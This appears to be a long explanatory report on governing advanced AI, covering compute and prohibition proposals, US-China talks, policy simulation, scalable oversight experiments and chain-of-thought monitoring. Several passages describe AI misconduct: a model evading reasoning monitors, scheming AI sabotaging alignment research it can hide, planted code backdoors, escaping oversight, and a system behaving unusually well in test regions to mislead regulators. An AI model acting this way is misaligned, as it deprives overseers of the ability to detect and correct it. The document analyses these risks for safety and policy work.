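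Plan A calls for publishing research that the draft would forbid, which helps cheats as well as inspectors. In *Additional research for Plan A*, an author replies to a reader worried about this that algorithms spread to secret projects but computers don't, so the plan slows algorithmic progress and lets compute grow. The two proposals are therefore more alike than the table suggests, because both depend on slowing the development of better algorithms.

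### Prohibition and its price

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Andrea Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues that governments should act now to ban superintelligence outright instead of "waiting for another warning shot". The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, also calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support for development and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI scientists.

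A ban is easier to explain than a 90-page scenario, so it may win more support. But enforcing it would require predicting which training runs would produce superintelligence, and nobody has a reliable test for that. Any government that enforced a ban would probably use something like the draft's compute limits, with the same weaknesses.

Delay could also lead to more deaths, because superintelligent AI might cure diseases. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligent AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year delay would result in 60 million more deaths, or about 0.7 per cent of everyone alive. Counting only lives, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. If superintelligent AI would have prevented every death, the threshold would be about 7 points.

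Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. At that level of risk, a delay would pass even the stricter test if it removed most of the risk, but would fail both tests if it only postponed it. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a thousand should reject the delay whether it removes the risk or postpones it. Alexander expects Plan A to sacrifice much less than a ban, because its slower AI would still produce very fast growth and cancer cures by 2035.

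### If the economy already depends on AI

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these agreements are much better suited to preventing a dangerous dependence than to governing one that already exists. Once there is a system that can cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments have to control how people use it, which requires more invasive measures than limits on training. If they limited only training, a superintelligent system that ran the ports would keep running them, and nobody could train a safer replacement.

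Plan A has a similar weakness. *Additional research for Plan A* says covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began in the middle of an intelligence explosion, and recommends starting it at least a year before AI can fully automate coding. Forecasts suggest that could happen in 2027, which would leave very little time to get a deal in place.

Some of the inspections would still work afterwards. People could count chips, seal a building and measure its electricity use, however intelligent the system inside is. Finding out what the chips were computing would be harder, and inspectors would probably need AI to do it. A report on a data centre is weak evidence if the system that runs the centre wrote it. Plan A has AI systems from different developers watch one another, which helps only if they don't share faults.

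The threat to destroy computers becomes harder to use as the economy comes to depend on them. In Plan A, AI and robots do about 20 per cent of all work by value in 2032 and about 85 per cent in 2035. A country might risk its data centres over a small violation in 2032, but three years later losing them would wreck its economy. Each side might then tolerate small violations, and a patient cheat could commit many. By 2040, when governments in the scenario start handing some powers to AI, people could no longer shut it all down. Plan A accepts this because it expects alignment to be solved by then, so the plan's safety eventually depends on the AI being trustworthy.

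### One authority for the whole world

*AGI and World Government* (2026), by the research group Forethought, considers what happens if the first project to build AGI gets far ahead of everyone else. After a large enough intelligence explosion, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army and disarm other countries without bloodshed. Whoever gave the project orders would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody had intended to create one. Forethought calls this a possibility worth preparing for, but holds its recommendations only tentatively.

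One proposal favors putting a superintelligent AI project under a coalition of democratic governments, because a company's rules aren't made for wielding political power and a single government could turn into a dictatorship. Each member would get a fixed share of the votes, based partly on its size. If votes followed population instead, a country could take control by creating millions of digital citizens. But fixed shares could become very unfair as countries change.

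Forethought would leave authoritarian countries out of the coalition, partly because it doubts that America would share power with everyone. It also argues that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people adds far more diversity of opinion than going from 100 million to all 8 billion. Even if that's right, it leaves open how the coalition would treat the billions of people without a vote. Forethought wants the coalition to promise them benefits and respect for their sovereignty, but those promises would be hard to believe from a coalition that could disarm anyone. China might also attack the project before it reached that point. Plan A avoids that danger by including China from the start.

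In 2006, Bostrom described a "singleton", a world with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, and it doesn't have to decide everything, as long as nobody can challenge it on the things that matter most. This would solve a regulator's problems with relocation and racing, because there would be no rival to move to or race against. But there would also be no outsiders to correct the singleton's mistakes, so a bad one could last indefinitely.

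To reduce the risk of permanent rule, Forethought suggests a temporary arrangement that members must renegotiate after a set number of years. Its model is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which began in 1964 under interim rules. America's representative, Comsat, initially held about 61 per cent, and the permanent agreement of 1971 capped any member's vote at 40 per cent. But the US needed other countries as partners and customers. A coalition with superintelligent AI might not need anyone else, so it could decline to renegotiate.

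Amodei also leans toward democratic governments acting together. He told CBS in September that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could, and suggested "some kind of joint governance" by several elected governments. He wasn't sure about handing his company over to them, and said the arrangement would take years to build. He has also written that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive next year. If he is right about both, joint governance will come too late for the period when it matters most. It could in principle operate after the transition, but only if the governments had gained control of the systems beforehand.

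Scher and colleagues answer the complaint about concentrated power by arguing that, without an agreement, one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. That is a good reason to prefer two governments to one company, but shared control by two governments still leaves most of the world with little influence. Alexander describes the other countries in Plan A as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". Hamamoto notes that the plan pays each American adult about $1 million in 2035 and people elsewhere an average of $9,000, which Plan A calls a concession to political reality.

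### US-China talks in late 2026

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. They have published no limits on training and no plan for inspections. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the September announcements. The two texts are nearly identical, except that the American one sets up a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese one an AI dialogue.

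US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods would be useful, but it wouldn't let either country see what the other is training. A warning channel also works only if the country that has the accident notices it and decides to report it.

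Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump told other Pacific leaders that America opposed global rules that could restrain AI, while Xi urged America and China to coordinate on safety. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that the two leaders agreed on minimum guardrails, but neither government has published any.

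Bessent did announce one understanding on 20 November, that both presidents wanted people involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions only keeping AI under human control, not military limits, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. In 2024, Xi and President Biden reached a narrower understanding that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons.

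More people in the industry are calling for a slowdown. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argued that being able to slow AI progress deliberately would let safety research catch up. Anthropic has since postponed training its next model, though Amodei still opposes a general pause. Kokotajlo, who testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September, now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese developers build largely on American progress. If he is right, America would lose less of its lead by acting alone than the simple game suggests, although that lead was already small, at six months by Scher and colleagues' estimate.

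In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, The Straits Times expects the presidents to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, with their dispute over AI chips still unresolved.

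## Can AI predict the effects of rules for AI?

Governments that want to regulate AI, alone or together, have to guess how companies and AI systems will respond to a new rule, and AI might improve those guesses. Under one proposal, a regulator would simulate an economy that contains AI systems, test rules in it, and adopt the ones with acceptable outcomes.

Suppose the regulator wonders whether people should have to approve large automated payments. It would take these steps:

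1. Build a model of the firms, customers and AI agents that make payments, and adjust it until it resembles the real economy.
2. Choose an objective, such as small losses from wrong payments and short delays.
3. Pick a candidate rule, such as human approval for every payment above $10,000.
4. Let the simulated firms and agents respond to the rule, and measure the result. Then try other limits.
5. Test the most promising rule in one region.
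6. Compare the test with the prediction, correct the model, and revise the rule.

A government can try only a few rules in a decade, but it can test thousands in a computer simulation without hurting anyone. The simulation helps only if its firms respond roughly as real ones would.

### The AI Economist

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, used a loop like this to design taxes. Their simulated workers move around a map, gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for money. A worker's reward rises with its money and falls with the work it does. An AI planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of every simulated year, and all workers get an equal share of the revenue. The workers learn by trial and error how to increase their reward under the taxes, while the planner learns which taxes lead to the best results.

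The planner's objective was either equality multiplied by productivity or the workers' average well-being, with more weight on those who earn less. Zheng and colleagues compared its taxes with no taxes at all, a simplified version of US federal income tax, and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Saez's formula calculates tax rates from the distribution of income and from how much people's earnings fall when taxes rise.

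With four workers, the planner beat Saez's formula by over 12 per cent on the first objective and over 8 per cent on the second. With ten workers, it led by 8.6 per cent on the first and 2 per cent on the second. This is partly because the formula ignores trade between workers. When the planner raised taxes on the best builder, that worker bought less wood and stone, so poorer workers earned less too. In a much simpler economy without trade, the planner set nearly the same taxes as the formula, which is a good sign that the learning method works.

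The workers also learned to avoid tax, though nobody had programmed them to. Those with high incomes earned a lot in some years and little in others, so more of their income fell into brackets with low rates. The planner's taxes still did better than the alternatives.

In the first version of *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) reported that taxes designed by an AI beat Saez's formula by 16 per cent in simulation, on a combined measure of equality and productivity. When paid participants played the game online, the AI's taxes did only about as well as the formula on that measure, but they did better on weighted well-being.

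That was still a game about building houses, with no companies, banks, inheritance or emigration. The 2021 planner's taxes were highest on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lower just above and below that range, and Zheng and colleagues could give no intuitive explanation for such schedules. They write that their results "are not ready to be implemented as real-world policy". A follow-up on pandemic policy, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), contains a similar warning.

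### Language models as simulated people

More recent simulations often use language models to play the workers, because these models have learned a lot about how people behave. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a model to play 100 American workers, each with a short biography and an income based on census data. The same model also played a planner, which repeatedly adjusted tax rates based on the results. On the chosen measure of welfare, the planner's taxes scored 93 per cent higher than current federal rates, while a schedule based on Saez's approach scored 114 per cent higher. In *TaxAgent* (2025), a language-model planner beat Saez's approach, so the better method seems to depend on the simulation.

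Karten and colleagues checked that the simulated incomes matched the census and compared the taxes with economic theory, but they didn't check whether the simulated workers responded to a tax change as real people do. The workers' responses may even come from the biographies given to the model. One has the model play an entrepreneur for whom higher taxes "feel like a punishment for success".

Other researchers have checked simulations in different ways, but these checks also leave the response to a new rule largely untested. *Empowering Economic Simulation Through Situation-Aware Llm-Driven Generative System* (2026) compares fluctuations in simulated output and prices with real statistics. Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, let a language model set policy inside six macroeconomic simulators and scored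 the simulated results. This is better than judging whether the model's advice sounds sensible, but any mistakes in the simulators affect the scores. *AgentEconomist* (2026) comes closest to the proposal, with simulated households, firms, a bank and a government that can respond to shocks such as AI regulation. Few countries have regulated AI for long, so there is little real data to compare those responses with.

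Simulated people can respond to economic changes very differently from real ones. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a simulation in which 100 AI agents worked, shopped and ran businesses on a map of Pokhara, Nepal. When 12 times as many tourists came, business revenue rose 4.6-fold, but wages hardly changed and the agents repriced only 0.3 per cent of menu items. Agents that received a windfall spent 3 to 4 per cent of it, whereas people typically spend 20 to 50 per cent. A government that used this simulation to estimate the effect of a tax rebate would predict at most a fifth of the extra spending.

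This is less of a problem if AI agents will also do the buying and selling in the real economy. A regulator could then simulate the economy with the same models that companies use, and the agents' tendency to spend little would be useful information. But when Regmi and colleagues replaced the model behind the agents with another, every outcome they measured changed. Companies replace their models every few months, so a simulation could be out of date before the regulator had finished the real test. A weaker model also can't show what a superintelligent system would do, so the regulator would have to put the superintelligent system into the simulation, where, as in other tests, it might behave better than usual.

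### What AI forecasters have shown

An AI system could also predict a rule's effects without a simulation, by reading the news and weighing the evidence as human forecasters do. AI has become very good at some kinds of forecasting. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a field of hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth in the forecasting competition, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One question was whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

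It is less clear that AI has caught up with the best human forecasters. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July, several systems are statistically indistinguishable from people with exceptional forecasting records. But the institute last collected those people's forecasts in 2024 and extrapolates from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this old baseline, though Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells human forecasts. Metaculus ran a more direct comparison in spring 2026, in which ten professionals and a team of the best bots answered the same 99 questions. The professionals had a large lead in 2025, but this time their lead was small enough to be chance. However, nine of the ten professionals did better than every individual bot.

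Forecasters in these contests mostly predict what will happen within a few months. A regulator needs to know what would happen if it adopted a rule, and whether the rule would be the cause. Governments often tighten rules after accidents, so a forecaster could correctly predict that countries with strict AI rules will have more accidents, even if the rules prevent some. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on "if" questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts interviewed for the article expect gradual improvement but think top human forecasters are still ahead.

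*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four language models on 40 real policies whose effects economists had already measured. Asked whether an outcome rose, fell or stayed the same, the models were right 69 per cent of the time. The best of them, GPT-5.2, was right 94 per cent of the time, so this weakness may be disappearing. But the studies were well known, and the models had probably read about most of them. Even so, they were right only 39 per cent of the time about the Israeli day-care centres where fines for late pick-up made parents arrive later.

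He also found that the models were easy to mislead. When the prompt included a false claim that analysts agreed a policy had no effect, accuracy on these questions fell from 72 to 34 per cent. A company that opposed a rule could exploit this by paying for many reports that the rule is useless.

Researchers can use a game to test whether AI predicts the effects of a policy, because they can replay a game without the policy, which they can't do with history. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. The researchers save a game, change one thing, such as a country's form of government, and play on to see whether the AI predicted the result. In ordinary forecasts, without such a change, the average error on numerical questions was almost five times as large 210 turns ahead as 30 turns ahead. The paper also cites an analysis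 of forecasts of how much money each civilisation would have. At the longest horizons, about half the amounts were lower than a level the model had given them only a 10 per cent chance of falling below.

Freeciv has fixed rules and computer opponents that don't learn, so the real economy is probably harder to predict. Forecasters usually start from how often something happened before and adjust a little. This works well when the next four months resemble the last four, but an economy that AI is remaking has few useful precedents. A forecast of a rule's effects in five years also depends on what AI will be able to do by then, and Astral Codex Ten notes that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year.

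### When the rule changes behaviour

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas pointed out that past patterns can break when policy changes, because people adjust to the new policy. This problem, known as the Lucas critique, applies to any model that learns mainly from past data, such as the one in *Policy4OOD* (2026), which searches for the policies that would best reduce opioid overdoses.

Suppose wrong payments cost a country $100 million a year, of which $80 million comes from payments above $10,000. If human reviewers catch 75 per cent of the losses on payments they check, past data suggest that reviewing all large payments would save $60 million. But reviews cause delays, so AI agents start splitting large payments into smaller ones. If they do this with 90 per cent of large payments, and the errors are otherwise the same, the losses look like this:

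| Yearly losses | Before the rule | Predicted | After agents split payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments above $10,000 | $80 million | $20 million | $2 million |
| Smaller payments | $20 million | $20 million | $92 million |
| Total | $100 million | $40 million | $94 million |

The rule saves $6 million, a tenth of the predicted amount. A regulator who looked only at large payments would see losses fall by 97.5 per cent and think the rule had worked even better than expected. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being useful once people make it a target.

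American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000. So many people split their deposits to avoid these reports that Congress made the practice a crime in 1986. A regulator could therefore predict this particular trick.

Zheng and colleagues say that their method doesn't suffer from the Lucas critique, because the simulated workers adapt to every change in taxes. Their claim holds for tricks the simulation allows, such as moving income from one year to another. If simulated agents could split payments, they would probably learn to, and the regulator could fix the rule before adopting it. But an agent can't discover a trick that the simulation leaves out, such as keeping a running tab with a supplier and settling only the difference. A superintelligent system would be particularly good at finding such tricks in the real economy.

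### Knowledge the regulator doesn't have

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no central planner can collect the knowledge needed to run an economy, because it is spread across millions of people. For example, a dispatcher who knows that a half-empty lorry leaves on Thursday might offer a discount to fill it. Customers can respond to the price without knowing about the lorry. The dispatcher doesn't report the empty space to a statistics office, so a regulator's model of the economy wouldn't include it.

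AI weakens this objection somewhat, because agents that arrange freight could record every lorry and every offer. But the companies that run the agents would hold those records, so the regulator would depend on the businesses it regulates for data. Some knowledge also doesn't exist until people have to choose. Patients may not know how much extra they would pay to see a human doctor until a clinic charges for it.

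But a regulator needs to know much less than a planner. It can estimate whether requiring human approval would reduce payment losses without knowing about every lorry. Hayek's objection is therefore much stronger against using a simulation to manage a whole economy than against using it to compare a few simple rules.

### When the regulated system predicts the regulator

A company can also use AI to predict what its regulator will do. The forecasting start-up Mantic already gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its sector and has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

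If the regulator published its simulation, a superintelligent system could search it for loopholes. Suppose one in 100,000 possible strategies gets around a rule. A regulator that tries 1,000 strategies at random has about a 1 per cent chance of finding one that works, while a system that tries a million is almost certain to find one. The regulator could keep the simulation secret, but then citizens couldn't check it, and Zheng and colleagues want any real policy based on such simulations to be fully transparent.

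If a system expected a bad result in the real test to lead to a strict rule, it could also mislead the regulator by being unusually careful in the test region until the regulator had chosen a mild rule. The regulator would then correct its model with data that didn't reflect the system's usual behavior.

### Checking an action before it happens

It may be easier to predict what one action will do than how a whole economy will respond to a law. A regulator could therefore require an AI system to pass a safety check before it takes certain actions.

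David Dalrymple and colleagues describe one such check in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes how actions affect the world, a safety specification defines what is acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. For a power grid, the specification might be that no line carries more than its safe load. Before the system reroutes power, the verifier would have to show that every line would stay within its safe load for any demand in a given range. When certainty is impossible, the guarantee can be a probability, such as a less than one-in-a-million chance of an overload.

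The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model leaves out hackers, a proof that the lines are safe may be worthless during a cyberattack. The method also suits power lines better than markets, because people in markets change their behaviour when a regulator announces a rule.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency started a £59 million programme in 2024 to develop these methods. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) still describes suitable world models as "challenging to construct". Nobody has publicly demonstrated such a guarantee for an AI system that runs a large part of an economy.

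Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a different design called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would develop theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions with probabilities, but it wouldn't pursue goals in the world. People could ask it how likely an AI agent's planned action is to cause serious harm, and block the action if the risk is too high.

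Suppose Scientist AI is 90 per cent confident in a theory that puts the risk of a payment system's plan at 0.1 per cent, and 10 per cent confident in one that puts it at 20 per cent. The average risk is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.09 per cent, so the plan passes if the limit is 5 per cent. A more cautious rule would block it, because one plausible theory puts the risk at 20 per cent.

A capable agent could keep proposing plans until one passed. If Scientist AI underestimated the risk of 1 per cent of harmful plans, about ten out of every 1,000 harmful plans would get through. It would need to be especially accurate about the unusual plans that a superintelligent agent might find, which are probably the hardest to judge. Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, with about $30 million in funding. The design is still a research goal, and there is no public evidence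 that it can judge a superintelligent agent's plans.

### Choosing the objective

Someone also has to decide what counts as serious harm, or as a good outcome in a simulation. Zheng and colleagues found that this choice can change which policy ranks higher. Saez's formula always scored higher than the simplified US tax on weighted well-being, but often scored lower on equality multiplied by productivity.

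Suppose a simulation predicts that rule A leads to output of 100 and equality of 0.6, while rule B leads to output of 80 and equality of 0.8. If the objective is output times equality, B wins by 64 to 60. If the objective gives output more weight, using output squared times equality, A wins by 6,000 to 5,120. A better simulation could correct the predicted output and equality, but it couldn't show which formula to use.

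A vote doesn't guarantee a fair choice either. In one of Karten and colleagues' simulations, two of three workers kept electing each other as planner, and the third ended up about 25 per cent worse off. Real democracies use constitutional rights to protect minorities from this, and a regulator could reject any rule that violates such rights, however well it scores.

Zheng and colleagues warn that someone could use a future version of their system to increase inequality and hide behind the AI's recommendation. A legislature could make this harder by setting the objective before anyone runs the simulation and requiring the regulator to publish how each rule scores on other objectives.

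## Can AI supervise more capable AI?

A regulator that can't predict what a superintelligent system will do can still try to catch its mistakes as it works. People are too slow to do this alone. If a system makes 10 million payments a day and a person needs 20 minutes to check one, checking them all would take more than 400,000 full-time reviewers. People's knowledge is also too narrow. Someone who understands payments may miss a flaw in the software that sends them, and perhaps nobody understands a method the system has just invented.

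Scalable oversight is the usual name for methods that let a weaker supervisor, usually helped by AI, check a stronger system.

### Critics and debates

The simplest method is to have an AI critic look for problems, so that people check only what it flags. If the critic flagged one in 1,000 of 10 million daily payments, about 420 reviewers could check the flagged payments. But if one payment in 100,000 were harmful and the critic caught 95 per cent of those, it would find 95 harmful payments a day and raise about 9,900 false alarms. Reviewers would probably get used to dismissing its warnings.

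AI models trained to criticise another model's work are more useful when mistakes are common. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out errors in code that ChatGPT had written. People who reviewed code with its help did better than people without it 60 per cent of the time. CriticGPT also reported errors that didn't exist, but people working with it did so less often than it did alone.

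In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges couldn't read but the debaters could quote. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without any help. However, quotations are easy to check, and a judge of a debate about interest rates may have no evidence that is as easy to verify.

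### How large a gap can a supervisor handle?

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well oversight works as the supervised system gets stronger. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini".

| Game | What the Guard does | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers discuss and vote on who the hidden killer is | 13.5% |
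| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor looks for a flaw that a model has planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping, in a story that another model narrates | 9.4% |

The gap is in Elo points, the rating system that chess players use. If the Guard's rating in a game is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

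p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The chance is 50 per cent with equal ratings and about 9 per cent if the Houdini is 400 points ahead.

Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings for each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, and compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The 400 points in the table are points on this general rating. In Debate and Wargames, greater general ability helped the Guard but hardly helped the Houdini. In Backdoor Code it helped the Houdini more, but only because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked, not because they hid them better.

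Debate's 51.7 per cent is only slightly better than the 50 per cent a judge would get by flipping a coin, though it is much higher than the other results. The estimates assume that the supervisor uses the best number of intermediate steps, and the success rates fall as the capability gap between the supervisor and the AI it supervises grows. By comparison, American regulators want the chance of core damage in a nuclear reactor to be below one in 10,000 a year.

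The exact percentages won't carry over to a system that runs freight or payments. Engels and colleagues instructed their models to act as villains, many of the backdoors were obvious to people, and describing an escape in a story is much easier than escaping. Their method is more useful to a regulator than the percentages, because the regulator could use it to test supervisors and supervised systems at several levels of ability and see which side improves faster.

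### A chain of supervisors

If a large gap is too hard to supervise, people could divide it into smaller ones. They would check an AI slightly stronger than themselves, and once they trusted it, it would check a stronger one, and so on up to the superintelligent system. The whole chain works only if every step works. If ten steps each succeed 95 per cent of the time and fail independently, the chance that all of them succeed is

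0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

For the whole chain to succeed 99 per cent of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.9 per cent of the time.

A shorter chain of supervisors has fewer steps that can fail, but each supervisor then faces a much stronger system. Suppose the top system is 1,000 Elo points above the first supervisor, supervision across a 100-point gap has a 95 per cent chance of success, and a gap of a given size is equally hard at every level. Under the Elo formula, every extra 400 points in the gap multiplies the odds of failure by ten.

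| Steps | Gap at each step | Chance that a step succeeds | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 points | 96% | 46% |
| 10 | 100 points | 95% | 60% |
| 5 | 200 points | 91% | 64% |
| 2 | 500 points | 66% | 43% |
| 1 | 1,000 points | 10% | 10% |

Even the best chain in this example fails more than a third of the time. Engels and colleagues found that extra steps help most in games that favour the supervisor. In games that favour the supervised system when the two are equally capable, a single step seems to be best, although it will probably fail too.

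The 60 per cent figure assumes that failures at different steps are independent, which may not be true. If failures tend to occur together, the chance that all ten steps succeed is higher, and could be as high as 95 per cent. But shared flaws would also make a second supervisor at each step less useful. If two supervisors each missed 5 per cent of problems independently, both would miss only 0.25 per cent, and the ten-step chain would succeed 97.5 per cent of the time. If both always missed the same problems, the second would add nothing. A flaw might also grow along the chain, because each system helps to decide whether the next one is trustworthy. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, so they couldn't measure this.

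A regulator would also have trouble finding out whether a step succeeds 95 per cent of the time. If it planted 200 known errors and the supervisor caught 190, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 91 to 97 per cent. Over that range, a ten-step chain's chance of success runs from 39 to 74 per cent. The test would also cover only the kinds of errors that people know how to make.

The chain has to work again for each new generation of AI. If each generation has a 5 per cent chance of permanently escaping oversight, people are more likely than not to have lost control after 14 generations. If a new generation arrives every three months, that takes three and a half years.

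### From weak teachers to automated researchers

In 2023 OpenAI tested a simple version of the problem by using a weak model to supervise a strong one. It trained GPT-4 on answers, including mistakes, from a model about as capable as GPT-2. GPT-4 did much better than the weaker model. When the training also reinforced GPT-4's own confident answers, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The result was encouraging, but the weak supervision still did not bring out everything GPT-4 could do.

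OpenAI's Superalignment team, which ran the experiment, had given itself four years to work out how to align superintelligence. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after both its leaders left. One former member wrote in section IIIc of *Situational Awareness*, "Superalignment", that current techniques for steering AI wouldn't scale to superhuman systems.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic later gave the same kind of problem to AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* describes how the agents propose ideas, run experiments and build on the results. The researchers measured success by the share of the gap between teacher and student that the training recovers. If the teacher scores 60 and the fully trained student would score 80, a student that scores 75 after learning from the teacher has recovered 15 of the 20 points, or 75 per cent.

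Wen and colleagues report that the agents outperformed human researchers. A third-party summary, *Autonomous Claude Researchers Unlock Near-Full Model Potential in Lab*, gives the figures as 23 per cent for people after seven days and 97 per cent for nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But the agents could see how well each method worked because the experimenters already knew how well the student could perform, which nobody will know for a superintelligent system.

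*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, tested whether AI agents could reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery of users and giving in to prompts designed to bypass safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents found fixes for all ten without making the models less capable. On deception, they closed 85 per cent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20 per cent. The best methods also worked on tests that the agents hadn't seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

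This is good evidence that AI can do useful alignment research, at least when success is easy to measure. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public benchmarks already measured them. No benchmark exists for a flaw that appears only once a system runs a country's ports. The comparison with people may also overstate the AI's ability, since the AI could improve its methods through repeated testing. A model 4.7 times larger is still only a modest step toward superintelligence.

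*Can we safely automate alignment research* describes two ways to evaluate alignment research done by AI, by checking the results and by checking the process that produced them. Both are harder if the AI is scheming, or pretending to cooperate while it pursues other goals. It might then do honest work on the benchmarks and sabotage the research that people can't check. Amodei similarly warns that people may not be able to trust AI's work on alignment, though he calls AI an "incredibly valuable tool" for this research in a statement that thezvi quotes.

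Christiano expects better methods of grading AI's work to help for the next few generations of models. But according to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He hopes that AI will find a solution during the intelligence explosion. People would have very little time to check that solution, and the systems proposing it would themselves need supervision.

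### When written reasoning reveals less

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use other models to check this "chain of thought" for signs of misconduct. This monitoring is one of the few ways to catch a bad plan before the system carries it out.

This method worked less well on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. When Astra misbehaved, its written reasoning contained less evidence of it. *Astra is hard to monitor* says that OpenAI tested the model both under ordinary conditions and with incentives to evade monitoring. It predicts that within a year, chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to serve its current purpose.

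OpenAI concluded that Astra could evade its monitors, based mainly on tests in which it told the model to evade them. The company found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that require little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break safety and security rules.

Better behaviour doesn't necessarily make up for weaker monitoring. Suppose an older model breaks a rule in 1 per cent of its tasks and monitors catch 90 per cent of the violations, leaving undetected violations in 0.1 per cent of tasks. If a newer model breaks rules half as often but monitors catch only 60 per cent of the violations, the undetected share doubles to 0.2 per cent of tasks. The developer would see fewer violations and might wrongly conclude that the new model was safer to deploy.

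OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said that monitoring may become less effective as models do more computation without writing it down (Business Today, *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*). Astra uses a "looped" design that passes information through the same parts of the network several times. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard. If hidden reasoning makes models cheaper or more capable, the only company to avoid it will lose business, just as a firm does when it alone keeps human review.

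### Barak's plan and the missing cap

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI. Aligned systems would have to stay more capable than misaligned ones and use that lead to keep the misaligned ones too weak to endanger the world. According to thezvi, Barak doesn't think people will manage this on the current path.

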